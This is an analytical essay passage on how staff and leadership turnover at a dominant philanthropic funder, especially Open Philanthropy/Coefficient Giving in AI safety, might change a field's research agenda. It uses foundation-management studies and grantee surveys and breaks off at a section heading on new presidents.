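# Staff and Leadership Turnover at a Dominant Funder as a Cause of Change in Research Agendas

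## How one person's judgment shapes a foundation's grants

A charitable foundation spends most of its money on grants to other organisations. Large foundations hire specialists, usually called program officers, who find, investigate and recommend grants in one field. These specialists and the leaders who approve their recommendations leave or change posts, and successors take over. One such change rarely matters much to researchers in a field that many foundations support. But if a single foundation pays for much of the field, a successor who wants different work may shift the field's agenda, meaning the questions and methods on which its organisations spend their time.

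AI safety is a field of this kind. Its technical research covers how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to measure their dangers. Its largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, made its first grants in the field in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the funder's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Several of the people who chose the AI grants have since left or changed roles, and over the same years AI safety researchers took up new questions. Whether the staff changes affected which questions researchers took up depends partly on how much influence one person has over a foundation's grants.

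### From first contact to an approved grant

*Foundation Strategies for Attracting and Managing Talent* (Shmavonian, 2003) reports how the presidents and human-resources heads of 13 American foundations, most of them large, described their program officers' work. An officer answers enquiries and turns most of them down. For the rest, the officer examines the applicant's record, leadership and finances, and judges whether the plan is sensible and timely. After approval the officer manages the grant, which can include working with the grantee to change its approach. Every grant also needs paperwork for the board, typically each quarter, and goes through several layers of management before reaching it. Shmavonian interviewed no program officers, so the account gives only senior managers' view. It still suggests that officers are hard to control, since one executive said that "the better program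 professionals are unmanageable".

Open Philanthropy built a shorter approval process. Helen Toner, who managed its grant process, described the steps in *Our Grantmaking So Far* as the organisation prepared to make more grants in 2016. An officer hears of an opportunity, often from somebody in the field, and decides whether to pursue it. A short round of questions follows about why to make this grant, how much to give, what the money would pay for, who else might fund it, and what could go wrong. The officer then asks colleagues for permission to express "strong interest". This step is meant to spare applicants weeks of preparation for a grant the foundation does not want to make. With permission, the officer and applicant settle the details, the officer writes up the case, and senior program staff or members of the leadership team approve or refuse it. Sometimes another colleague questions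 the case intensively but cannot veto it.

Senior staff can stop a grant at two points, and the donors above them can also decline it. In 2017 Tuna was one of the two people who signed off on grants, and Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue. From mid-2015, most of the grants came from a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity, which legally owns the money and can in principle reject a recommended grant.

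Coefficient Giving has further shortened its approval chain. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute.

All of these powers let the officer refuse proposals. If an officer sets a proposal aside after one phone call, it will normally never reach anyone who could approve it, so an officer's rejections get far less scrutiny than recommendations. The officer's acquaintances matter for the same reason. Shmavonian suspected that officers short of time turn to people they already know, and a successor will know different people.

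### Three ways to delegate

Foundations differ in how much of this the officer decides. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and shared sign-off on its grants with Tuna. His *Projects, People and Processes* (2017) distinguished three ways for donors with little time to hand over the work of giving, using a grant for research into new malaria treatments as the running example.

Under project-based delegation, the officer finds the malaria researchers and presents their plan, and the donor or board decides whether to fund it. Karnofsky objects that the people deciding know much less about the field than the officer, who knows less than the applicant. Officers respond by recommending what they can easily justify to a non-specialist, which may differ from what they think best.

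In people-based delegation, the donor also hands the decision to the officer. For example, an officer becomes convinced that malaria research is worth funding, and the donor pays for it without knowing the details. The grant is then based on expertise, but its quality depends on having picked the right officer, and Karnofsky knew of no quick and reliable way to do that. Deference also leaves room for arbitrary choices, such as grants based on friendship. A donor who simply defers to impressive people will also tend to fund fields that are already popular.

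In process-based delegation, the donor sets criteria and a procedure. Reviewers score each malaria proposal on criteria such as significance and the applicant's track record, and a formula combines the scores. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, works largely this way. The method protects against favouritism, but it is slow and applicants learn to write for the criteria. Averaging many opinions also makes it hard to fund an unusual proposal that one well-informed person would have backed.

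Open Philanthropy wanted unusual proposals and aimed to make high-risk grants, a few of which might succeed on a large scale. Karnofsky thought people-based giving was ideal for this. The stated goal was to find officers who would make the decisions he and Tuna would have made with more time and knowledge. In practice, they kept some project-based checks, mostly to find out whether their trust in an officer was justified.

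### The 50/40/10 rule

The check was a rule about an officer's whole portfolio, meaning all the grants the foundation makes in that officer's field. Karnofsky called the rule an experiment, and Toner gives a more formal wording of it. For a $50 million portfolio, the rule works out as follows.

| What senior staff think of a grant | Share of portfolio | Out of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| They understand the case and support it | at least 50% | at least $25 million |
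| They are not persuaded, but can imagine supporting it if they knew more | up to 40% | up to $20 million |
| They may see no case for it at all, and leave it to the officer's discretion | up to 10% | up to $5 million |

The discretionary grants go through a much shorter approval process, with basic checks for risks to the foundation itself. The $20 million figure applies if the officer uses the whole discretionary allowance. An officer who uses none of it could put up to $25 million into grants of the middle kind. Either way, the officer can put up to half of the portfolio, $25 million, into work that their superiors do not personally find convincing.

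The more the foundation defers to the officer, the more of the portfolio depends on who holds the post. Suppose that the officer leaves and an equally able successor would have chosen differently for 40 per cent of the money, an invented figure. If the officer's judgment settles only the discretionary $5 million, the change of person redirects $2 million. If it also settles the grants that superiors merely find plausible, the change redirects $10 million. Under full people-based delegation, it redirects $20 million.

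Even the $25 million in grants that senior staff understand and support could change with a new officer. Senior staff can support many more proposals than they have money for, so the new officer could bring them an entirely different $25 million worth, each grant persuasive by itself, and replace the old list without any disagreement.

Trust in one officer does not automatically pass to the next. Karnofsky hoped to defer to each officer more as they came to understand each other, so a new officer starts with less freedom than their predecessor had at the end. For a while, the judgment of senior staff probably counts for more. Karnofsky also thought that officers who must justify their decisions tend to choose grants that are easy to defend. If he is right, grants made soon after a handover are likely to lean that way, whatever the new officer's own preferences.

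A vacant grantmaking job may also go unfilled. Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move more than $100 million. Muehlhauser writes that hiring rounds there routinely end with fewer hires than planned, and that the money then usually waits another year. The piece is a recruitment appeal by the head of one of the teams, who has every reason to make the job sound important. A commenter objected that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, gives away millions through temporary evaluators who spend a month or two on the task. Muehlhauser replied that new staff would spend most of their time working out what a field lacks and finding somebody to found it, which takes much longer than judging applications. On either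 view an unfilled job does some harm, and the first grants to be lost are those that need slow, deliberate work.

Written procedures somewhat reduce the influence of one person's judgment. A request for proposals, a public call in which the funder lists the work it wants to pay for, can outlast the person who drafted the list. But staff have to read the proposals, and Muehlhauser mentions that Coefficient Giving closed one such call so that its grantmakers could spend their time creating new organisations.

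### What makes a funder dominant

A change of program officer affects the whole field only if grantees cannot easily find other funders. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars proposes that a funder is too dominant if no other funder could take over as a grantee's majority funder when it withdrew. Lewars thinks many of Coefficient Giving's grantees are in this position, so one program officer's decision can virtually settle whether they survive. He runs an advisory service for donors and a small fund of his own, and declares the conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving itself acknowledged in October 2025 that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy.

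The best current source for estimating Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, last updated on 1 November 2026. Its table of funders adds up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Open Philanthropy accounts for $409 million, or 72 per cent. Counting only its dedicated AI fund, and leaving out a second fund for global catastrophic risks, gives 67 per cent. Many of the entries are best guesses. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and the public records behind the $409 million omit some large grants. The table has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, a sizeable funder, and it excludes what AI companies and governments spend on safety. "About seven dollars in ten" is a fair estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropic funding in 2025, but the data don't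 support a much more precise figure.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving is expected to give about $1 billion of an expected total of $1.85 billion, or 54 per cent. The total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants in this area. Without that $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62 per cent. Its giving has grown very fast, but its share has probably fallen. Moskovitz, its donor, accounts for a slightly larger share because he also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

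Grantees vary considerably in how much they depend on one funder. Coefficient Giving reports that many of the strongest want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape it, is far more dependent. It received a $36 million grant in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), and Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post reports a further recommendation of more than $70 million over two years, or at least $35 million a year. Redwood's main funder would be hard to replace, since Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder in Manifund's table for 2025, moved $60 million to the entire field that year.

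### Four explanations for a change of agenda

Suppose an officer leaves a dominant funder, the portfolio changes, and a few years later the field is studying different things. At least four processes, alone or together, could have caused the change, so the new officer is not necessarily responsible.

Redirection means that an existing grantee changes its own research to suit the funder. A laboratory might drop a theoretical project and start building tests of dangerous capabilities because the new officer values such tests, even if the officer never asks for the change. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations wondered what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Officers do sometimes ask for changes, and Muehlhauser describes proposals that come in and get "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". Open Philanthropy's habit of giving money without conditions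 once it trusts a grantee works against redirection. Karnofsky explained that this allows for changes of plan.

In selection, the funder moves money from one grantee to another, or to a new one, without changing the research each grantee does. When Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research, it changed the balance of the field without requiring any existing laboratory to change its projects. An outsider counting papers by topic would still see a shift in the field's interests.

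In the case of a common cause, funder and grantees respond to the same outside evidence. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger writes that in early 2025 better AI models were making experimental safety research more practical. The foundation's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Researchers used the same models and could draw the same conclusion without any officer's encouragement. Staff still mattered, because when a funder acted on the evidence depended on who was there and how busy they were. The foundation had conceded in 2025 that it was slow to act, and that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for such work earlier.

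Grantees can also influence the funder. A researcher at a grantee develops a new line of work, the foundation hires that researcher as a program officer, and its portfolio moves towards that work. The appointment looks like the cause of the change, although the idea was already in the field. This route is ordinary. For example, a large foundation in Shmavonian's study did about nine tenths of its recruitment searches in-house, through networks that included its own grantees.

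A comparison of grants before and after a staff change cannot show why the grants changed, because different causes can produce identical totals. For example, an officer who favours interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might be replaced by one who favours tests of what models can do, and two years later the share of money for testing might have doubled. Existing grantees may have switched to testing to please the successor, or the successor may have funded different laboratories. New models may have made testing urgent, in which case the old officer would have done the same. Or the testing laboratories may have already won the argument before the foundation hired one of their people.

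Telling these explanations apart requires information that a list of grants does not contain. If redirection explains the shift, grantees who kept their funding changed their work after the officer's preferences became known. If selection explains it, the continuing grantees carried on as before. If there was a common cause, researchers who never took the funder's money should also have changed their work at about the same time. If the influence ran in reverse, the grantees changed their minds before the funder did.

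A staff change may also result from a new direction, since a foundation's leaders may choose the direction first and then look for an officer to carry it out. Shmavonian raised this possibility, and also the possibility that foundations sometimes announce a new direction to ease out an unproductive employee. Shmavonian then asked what proportion of an officer's grantees remain in the portfolio after the officer leaves, but gave no figure.

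## What surveys of grantees show about individual program officers

Surveys can show how much a grantee's experience of a foundation depends on which officer it deals with, but answering Shmavonian's question would take the foundation's grant records. Most of the published survey evidence comes from the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a research organisation in Massachusetts that runs confidential surveys of grantees for the foundations that support them. By 2025 it had more than 60,000 replies about more than 350 funders. Its questionnaire has about 50 items, many of them ratings from 1 to 7. Foundations choose whether to take part, and some of them also give CEP money. They can add a question that asks grantees to name their main contact, which lets CEP compare officers within one foundation.

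### Officer or foundation

Kevin Bolduc, Phil Buchanan and Ellie Buteau of CEP published an early comparison, *Luck of the Draw* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2007). They used 2,040 replies from grantees of 129 program officers at 17 foundations to estimate how much of the difference in ratings came from the grantee, the officer and the foundation. Differences among grantees accounted for the largest share, since their expectations and past experiences vary. But the officer mattered more than the foundation for ratings of overall satisfaction, how approachable, responsive and fair the foundation was, how clearly it explained its goals and strategy, and its effect on the grantee's organisation.

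At the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, one of the article's examples, grantees of one officer rated the staff's responsiveness at 5.7, as low as the scores of the lowest-rated 5 percent of foundations. Grantees of another officer gave 6.9, close to the top of CEP's data. A new grantee would therefore learn little about what to expect from Mott's overall average, and much more from knowing who its officer is.

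Buteau, Glickman and Leiwant (2017), in *Relationships Matter*, repeated the exercise with 11,234 replies about 508 officers at 61 foundations, gathered between 2005 and 2015. For each rating, they set aside the variation among grantees of the same officer and divided the rest between officers and foundations. They classed a rating as shaped more by the officer if officers accounted for more than 60 per cent of that remainder, more by the foundation if foundations did, and equally by both otherwise.

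| What shapes the rating more | Ratings |
|---|---|
| The officer | Overall relationship; transparency; helpfulness of the selection process, of reporting and evaluation, of assessing progress and of dealing with the grantee's problems; total hours spent on the funder's requirements |
| Both about equally | Understanding of the grantee's goals, field and social context; awareness of its challenges; impact on its field and on the organisation; **pressure to modify its priorities** |
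| The foundation | Whether grantees get help besides money, and what kind; whether they get general operating support; the effect of the funding on their ability to continue the work |

The 60 per cent is a share of the variation left after setting aside differences among grantees of the same officer, and that remainder may be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of the variation in a rating lies among grantees of the same officer, 13 per cent between officers and 7 per cent between foundations. Officers then account for 65 per cent of the remaining 20, which puts the rating in the top row, but for only 13 per cent of all the variation between grantees. Buteau and colleagues do not give the size of the remainder for any rating. In their larger sample, the officer and the foundation came out as equal for impact on the grantee's organisation, which the 2007 article had credited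 mainly to the officer.

General operating support, in the bottom row, is unconditional, which makes a funder less able to redirect grantees' research. Who gets it depends more on the foundation than on the officer, so grantees may be as free to choose their own questions under a new officer as they were before.

Comparing officers is also difficult because foundations do not assign grantees to them at random. One officer typically handles the arts and another the environment, and their ratings may differ because the fields do. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's (CEP's) *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation 2021 Grantee Perception Report* (2022) shows that ratings differed significantly between the foundation's programmes on most measures. Bolduc and colleagues recognised the difficulty in 2007, comparing it to judging a surgeon whose patients die more often because the surgeon takes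 the hardest cases. They argued that officers and executives would surely offer this explanation for poor ratings if it were true, and rarely did, but this is weak evidence. CEP has since reported that programme area does not predict ratings across its data as a whole. That is stronger evidence against the explanation, although two programmes at the same foundation can still differ in budget, strategy and director.

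Even if officers do cause the differences, these studies compare colleagues working at the same time rather than officers with their successors. A successor usually inherits the predecessor's field, grantees and written strategy, so the two may differ much less than colleagues in different programmes do.

### Pressure to change priorities

Only one rating in the table directly concerns what grantees choose to work on. CEP asks grantees how much pressure they felt, while preparing their proposal, to change their organisation's priorities to give the proposal a good chance of funding, on a scale from 1 (no pressure) to 7 (significant pressure). The officer and the foundation influence the answers about equally, so the officer must account for between 40 and 60 per cent of what the two explain together. This is the best evidence in the CEP studies that a change of officer could affect agendas.

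Most grantees report little pressure. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *The David and Lucile Packard Foundation 2025 Grantee Perception Report* (2026) gives the median funder's pressure score as 2.13. Half of funders score between 1.90 and 2.40, and the highest score on record is 4.24. Packard scored 1.86, its lowest since 2006, based on 658 replies.

But the median funder's typical grant in this comparison covers only 4 per cent of the grantee's annual budget, so an organisation can decline to rearrange its work to get it. The scores therefore give a baseline for ordinary philanthropy and probably understate what grantees of a dominant funder feel.

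A funder can score low on pressure and still have a good deal of influence. CEP also asks grantees that took part in a formal evaluation how far it led them to change the evaluated work. The median funder scores 4.79 out of 7, and Packard scores 5.28. These may be minor changes in delivery, but they show that grantees can adjust their work during a grant without having felt much pressure when they applied. A researcher who thinks an officer's advice is sound and follows it may report no pressure.

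Grantees that report more pressure to modify their priorities tend to rate the relationship lower, so a strong relationship should not be read as a sign that the officer steers the grantee. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Working with Grantees* (Buteau, Buchanan and Chu, 2010) analysed 25,749 replies from grantees of 175 foundations. It measured the relationship as the average of five ratings: fairness, comfort in raising problems, responsiveness, clarity about goals, and consistency of information. Understanding of the grantee's goals was the best predictor of a high average. A grantee whose reported pressure was one standard deviation above the average rated the relationship about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, other things being equal (a standardised coefficient of −0.19). The 2017 study, with newer data and a somewhat different list of predictors, found a coefficient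 of −0.11. Neither study can establish which comes first, since a grantee that already dislikes an officer may hear an ordinary suggestion as pressure.

The officers whom CEP interviewed because their grantees rated them highly mostly try not to pressure them. Justin Laing of the Heinz Endowments tells grantees that they may do the work their own way, but that the foundation may stop funding it if it keeps failing. Elizabeth Love of the Houston Endowment asks applicants to call before they write anything, so that an organisation whose work does not fit can look elsewhere instead of changing its plans. Both officers respect grantees' priorities but still decide which ones get money. In the previous section's terms, they replace redirection with selection, which the pressure question is not designed to detect.

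### The Trump Foundation in Israel

The Eddie and Jules Trump Family Foundation, which works to improve mathematics and science education in Israeli secondary schools, is one funder whose grantees do report strong pressure. CEP's survey in May and June 2022 received replies from 52 grantees (a response rate of 65 per cent) and 32 partner organisations that received no grant.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Eddie and Jules Trump Family Foundation* (2022) describes the pressure as unusually high and rising. The foundation ranked higher on pressure, relative to other funders, than on any other rating in the survey, and a high rating on this question is unfavorable. CEP gives no average, but it found significantly more pressure than in 2014, 2016 or 2018. Grantees who rated the pressure 5 or higher also rated the foundation significantly lower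 on its impact on their field and on most aspects of its dealings with them.

The grantees' comments are more informative than the ranking. One complained that the foundation made organisations run programmes they thought unsuitable, because it had "a very clear and closed agenda and workplan". Another wrote that staff sometimes intervened in the contents of a programme and tried to impose their own ideas. Both describe redirection, though only as grantees reported it. The first grantee blamed the foundation's plan, which would survive a change of staff, and the second blamed the staff. The same group of grantees placed the foundation in the top 5 per cent for communicating its goals clearly.

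Grantees in 2022 were also significantly more likely to have had a recent change of main contact than grantees in any of the four earlier surveys. However, CEP found that grantees with a new contact and those without one rated their interactions with the foundation similarly, which is a reason to doubt that turnover explains the trend in ratings. Fewer respondents also had a new contact in 2018 than in 2016 (Center for Effective Philanthropy, 2020), but some ratings still fell. With 52 grantees, a moderate effect could easily go undetected, even at 90 per cent confidence, a looser threshold for significance than researchers usually use.

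### When the main contact changes

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) routinely asks grantees whether their main contact at the foundation has changed in the past six months. At the median funder in 2021, 14 per cent said yes, and the share at individual funders ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. The share is higher at large foundations with a lot of staff movement. It was 25 per cent at Hewlett in 2021 and 24 per cent at the Ford Foundation in CEP's *Grantee Perception Report* (2017).

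Results are mixed on whether a new contact lowers ratings. In the Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Funder-Grantee Relationships*, an undated page of survey results from a British funder, grantees with a recent change of contact gave significantly lower marks on most measures. At the Trump Foundation, a change of contact made no visible difference. Hewlett's figures by programme suggest that a change may do harm in one particular respect.

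| Hewlett programme, 2021 | Replies | Main contact changed in past six months | Clarity about goals and strategy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 222 | 32% | 5.45 |
| Gender Equity and Governance | 220 | 26% | 5.52 |
| Education | 156 | 20% | 5.66 |
| U.S. Democracy | 74 | 14% | 5.81 |
| Philanthropy | 32 | 10% | 5.59 |
| Performing Arts | 187 | 2% | 6.02 |

Excluding Philanthropy, which had 32 replies, grantees found Hewlett's goals less clear in programmes with more changes of contact. Six programmes are too few to prove anything, and they differ in many other ways. Transparency ratings did not follow the same pattern, since Gender Equity and Governance scored well on them despite its turnover. If the pattern for clarity is real, new officers would redirect research least just after a handover, because grantees that do not know what an officer wants cannot easily change their work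 to suit.

The Hewlett Foundation tries to give a new program officer few grant decisions for about the first six months. Because the survey window is also six months, many grantees with a new contact answer before that officer has chosen many grants. Their replies therefore reflect the disruption of the handover more than the new officer's preferences.

A change of contact may also coincide with a change of strategy. In the 2017 Ford survey, CEP advised the foundation to make handovers smoother so that grantees would keep a consistent understanding of its work. But the Ford Foundation's *In our Grantee Perception Report, there's room for improvement* acknowledges that many grantees saw the whole foundation as in transition and were unsure where it was heading. A grantee that gets a new officer while the foundation is changing its plans can't tell which change unsettled it.

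A better design would ask the same grantees the same questions before and after their officer left, and compare them with grantees whose officer stayed. No published survey appears to have done this, including those from 2025 and 2026. CEP's work on repeat surveys takes foundations as its unit and does not track individual officers, according to a methodological note (Center for Effective Philanthropy 2019). Buchanan, then CEP's president, wrote in *Staff Quality Matters* (2015) that CEP would try to study whether officers' length of service affects their ratings. *Relationships Matter* gives the tenure of the 11 officers interviewed for it, from 3.5 to 17.5 years, but does not test whether tenure affects ratings. The data for a proper comparison may well exist. Packard has surveyed its grantees 11 times since 2004 and Hewlett 8 times between 2003 and 2021, so CEP could in principle link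 the replies of long-standing grantees across a change of officer. It would also need a record of what each grantee was working on, which the questionnaire does not collect.

### Grantees who lost their funding

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Charities a Voice*, CEP surveys the organisations that a foundation supported during one fiscal year. This excludes applicants that an officer turned away and former grantees whose money ran out before that year began, which is a serious gap for the study of turnover.

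An officer might inherit 20 laboratories, decline to renew 8 because they do theoretical work, and replace them with 8 that build tests. A survey the following year would reach only the 12 that stayed and the 8 new ones, and all 20 could truthfully answer that nobody pressed them to change anything. The officer would get an excellent score on pressure even though 40 per cent of the portfolio had changed.

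Something like this might partly explain why Packard's pressure score fell from 1.99 to 1.86 in the two years before the 2025 survey. Over that period its teams wrote new strategies, and the foundation was ending its support for some grantees. Packard may have changed whom it funded without pressuring the grantees that remained, though CEP did not test this explanation. Grantees losing support are still surveyed while their last grant is running, and they are less satisfied. At Hewlett in 2021, the 93 respondents with phase-out grants gave significantly lower ratings than other respondents on most measures, including how well Hewlett understood their field.

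For *Foundation Exits* (2019), Behrens and Gordillo of the Dorothy A. Johnson Center for Philanthropy at Grand Valley State University e-mailed a survey to 134 foundations and 273 nonprofits that belonged to the association Independent Sector. Only 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed it. Of the nonprofits, 18 had lost money because a foundation closed, left the field or changed its strategy.

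The foundations most often said they left an area of work because of changes in their finances, leadership or funding priorities. More than half of the nonprofits noticed a change of program staff during the exit, and many of them described shifting messages and inconsistent direction as a result. The staff change was often a consequence of the decision to leave, as nearly 70 per cent of the foundations had moved staff between programmes to manage the exit. A grantee whose officer was replaced at around the time its money ended might reasonably have blamed the new officer for a choice that the board had made earlier. On average, four years passed between a foundation's decision to leave an area and its last grant there.

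Nearly 70 per cent of the nonprofits said they had not relied on the departing foundation, yet more than 60 per cent cut or ended programmes after losing its funding, and another 20 per cent made other changes, such as reducing staff. One organisation said it had less than three months' notice after eight or nine years of steady support, and had to change its staffing, programmes and goals. If this holds more widely, grantees underestimate how much their agenda depends on one funder until it leaves.

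With so few replies, each percentage stands for a handful of organisations; 60 per cent of 18, for example, is 11. Behrens and Gordillo warn that nonprofits with a bad experience may have been keener to answer. They also could not match the nonprofits to the foundations that had dropped them. Some foundations left a field after a change of leadership, and some nonprofits closed programmes after a foundation left, but the survey cannot show whether any of those closures resulted from a change of leadership.

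## What foundations say happens when program staff leave

Most foundations lose program staff at irregular intervals, but the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation in California, which gives about $500 million a year, limits every program officer and program director to one eight-year term. Its staff have often had to tell worried grantees what happens after a departure, and several have written about it. Among the foundations that Shmavonian studied in 2003, only Ford had fixed terms. It hired program staff for three years with one possible renewal, so they left after six years unless they were promoted.

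The eight-year limit explains only part of Hewlett's turnover. If all officers served eight full years and left at evenly spaced dates, about 6 per cent of grantees would get a new main contact in any six months. In the 2021 grantee survey, the figure was 25 per cent. Temporary cover may explain some of the gap, since a grantee assigned to a stand-in before the successor arrives changes contact twice. The rest presumably comes from early departures, reassignments and several terms ending close together. Hewlett's most careful handovers are for departures it can plan, so some grantees whose contact changed unexpectedly probably had a rougher handover.

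### Reasons for an eight-year limit

Paul Brest, a former president of Hewlett, said he would not have invented term limits but had come to think them "a very good thing". Bridgespan's *The case for term limits for staff* (2013) gives the reason that they stop relationships with grantees from clouding an officer's judgment.

Ruth Levine, who ran Hewlett's global development and population programme for eight years, told Catherine Cheney in *Q&A* (2019) that Hewlett seldom issues open calls for proposals, so its grants depend heavily on relationships. She said regular changes of staff bring in new relationships and ideas, though "not a dramatic overturning of what came before". She added that predictable vacancies had helped Hewlett diversify its staff more quickly.

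Daniel Stid, who directed Hewlett's grants on American democracy, gave four reasons in favor of term limits in Philanthropy Daily as his own term ended. A fixed term reminded him that the money was not his. He expected to be asking foundations for money again soon, which encouraged him to treat applicants as he would want to be treated. A successor would bring different views and contacts. Finally, he argued that term limits do not interfere with continuity.

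New staff can bring fresh ideas without disrupting continuity only if the resulting changes to grants are small or slow. If their contacts and ideas are worth having, some grants must change, so replacing the staff achieves less than Levine and Stid hope when hardly any do.

Fixed terms also have drawbacks. One executive in Shmavonian's study complained that they make staff think too much about their next job. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Departing Chief of One of America's Biggest Foundations* (2023) reports that Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president from 2012 to 2023, thought nobody should lead an organisation for more than 15 years but that a leader needs 10 to get anything done. If program directors also need 10 years, Hewlett's eight-year limit for them is too short.

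### The handover, step by step

The Hewlett Foundation has told its grantees to worry a little, but not a lot, when a program officer leaves. It says preparations begin about a year before a planned departure. A program associate who works on the same grants follows the officer's conversations with grantees more closely than usual, to pass on recent details. The officer spends many hours updating the files, which should include an assessment of each grantee's performance and potential.

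Other colleagues also know the grants. Grants management staff read every proposal and report, and officers ask a peer, known as a "proposal buddy", to review proposals and suggest questions. If the officer leaves before a successor arrives, the buddy can take temporary responsibility for a grant. Hewlett keeps payments going and tells grantees whom to contact.

The successor has few decisions to make in the first six months or so, and spends that time reading, learning the job and visiting grantees. Meanwhile the programme's written strategy stays in force, and Hewlett expects every grant to link clearly to some part of it.

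These steps preserve information and delay the successor's influence. In an invented example, suppose an officer leaves behind 30 three-year grants that expire at even intervals. Colleagues renew the five that expire during the successor's quiet first six months. The successor then decides on ten a year, and doesn't reach the last of the five renewed grants until three and a half years after arriving. Comparing the portfolio one year before the handover with the portfolio one year after would show little change, even if the successor eventually dropped half the grants.

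Other foundations prepared less carefully, at least in 2003. Shmavonian found that few had a formal way to record what a departing officer had learned, and that their leaders were disappointed with how they introduced new staff to the job. One human-resources head called the introduction "trial by fire". A foundation that loses somebody unexpectedly therefore probably suffers more disruption than Hewlett did.

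### Strategies and the people who write them

Kramer promised continuity more strongly than his colleagues did. Answering a grantee's question, he said that Hewlett's strategies "exist independently of the staff members who conceive of and execute them", and that the foundation does not abandon a line of grants because staff change. Stid quoted the answer with approval.

But the staff who carry out the strategies also write them. In a farewell essay for the Hewlett Foundation, Stid recalled joining to develop the democracy strategy and lead its grantmaking. Hewlett revises its strategies every four or five years, so a director who serves a full term should lead at least one revision. Stid expected his successor to spend three or four years on strategies launched the year before, then lead the next rewrite. A written strategy protects grantees from a new director's preferences for roughly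 those three or four years.

Even when a foundation's strategy stays the same, someone has to judge which grants fit it. Hewlett advises grantees to understand how their work fits the strategy, partly so that they can explain it to a new officer who "may not immediately see the link". An officer who never sees the link can decline to renew a grant without departing from the strategy.

Levine's term shows how much can change within a continuing programme. Hewlett continued its decades-old support for reproductive health and rights. Levine's team also started a small portfolio on women's economic empowerment, which covers tax, social protection and labour policy, and built up another on helping governments use evidence. Grantees changed Levine's own views in the middle of her term, with no handover involved. In at least two decades of development work, she had never come across a group like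 WIEGO, which helps street vendors, waste pickers and domestic workers to organise. WIEGO and other grantees convinced her of the importance of organisations run by the people they serve.

Stid's programme also changed direction under a single director. It began by trying to improve law-making in Congress, reform elections and encourage civic engagement. Inside Philanthropy's *Big Ideas, Big Giving* (2023) reports that it then changed substantially during the Trump presidency, the spread of online disinformation and the 2020 election. A change of director cannot explain this shift, which was probably a response to events outside the foundation.

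### Grants outside the strategy

Kramer's claim also depends on grants following the written strategy. In *Beyond the Veneer of Strategic Philanthropy*, Patrizi and Heid Thompson (2010) describe a foundation whose program officers did not know, when an executive asked, how much money went into each strategy. The foundation began labelling its grants by strategy and found that 55 per cent fell outside all of them. If officers chose those grants on their own judgment, more than half of the grants could change when the officers did, even if every strategy stayed the same.

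The figure comes from one unnamed foundation and counts grants, not dollars. Some of the 55 per cent may have had nothing to do with officers' preferences, since trustees and presidents have favourite causes too. Hewlett did not attend the 2008 meeting of 28 foundations that the article draws on. It requires a link between each grant and a strategy, so its own figure should be much lower. Patrizi and Heid Thompson want foundations to revise strategies as they learn from their grants, so they would not count every departure from a plan as a failure. But they also found that few foundations had even a basic way to track grants by strategy, and without one a foundation cannot tell whether its grants still follow its strategy after a change of staff.

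Staff of the same foundation may also use its strategy in different ways. For *Beyond the Rhetoric*, a Center for Effective Philanthropy study, Bolduc, Buteau and colleagues invited the chief executives of 50 randomly chosen large American foundations to take part. Twenty-one agreed, and the researchers interviewed 42 chief executives and program officers about how they decide what to fund. They sorted the respondents into four types. "Charitable bankers" assess each request as it arrives. "Total strategists" work from a plan based on conditions outside the foundation, with a stated reason why the money should achieve the goal. The other two types fall in between. Only about half of the respondents were the same type as their colleague at the foundation.

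The four types were about equally common, so two people paired at random would have matched about a quarter of the time. Working for the same foundation therefore seems to lead people to make decisions in more similar ways, and most of the mismatched colleagues were only one type apart. The study covers how people reach decisions, and two people of different types might still choose the same grants. But it suggests that a successor who inherits a written strategy may rely on it much more, or much less, than the predecessor did.

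What the total strategists reported also counts against Kramer's claim. Most said that their foundations had not always worked this way, and that the change usually came with a new chief executive, program officer or board member who cared about strategy. The change always involved cutting some existing work. One respondent's foundation went from hundreds of grants to a few.

### How far to trust the staff

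Program staff are reliable sources on a foundation's rules, such as who covers for an officer who leaves and how long a newcomer waits before making many decisions. They are also credible when they admit something awkward, as Levine did in describing how much grants depend on relationships.

Foundations' assurances of continuity deserve less weight. Hewlett wrote its description of the handover to calm anxious grantees. Stid admitted to looking back through "rose-tinted lenses", and he expected to need foundations' money again. Stid, Brest and Levine did not report what share of grantees kept their funding after a handover, which would test the claim. They also could not know what another person in the same job would have funded. Grantees whom a successor dropped might describe the process differently.

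### New presidents

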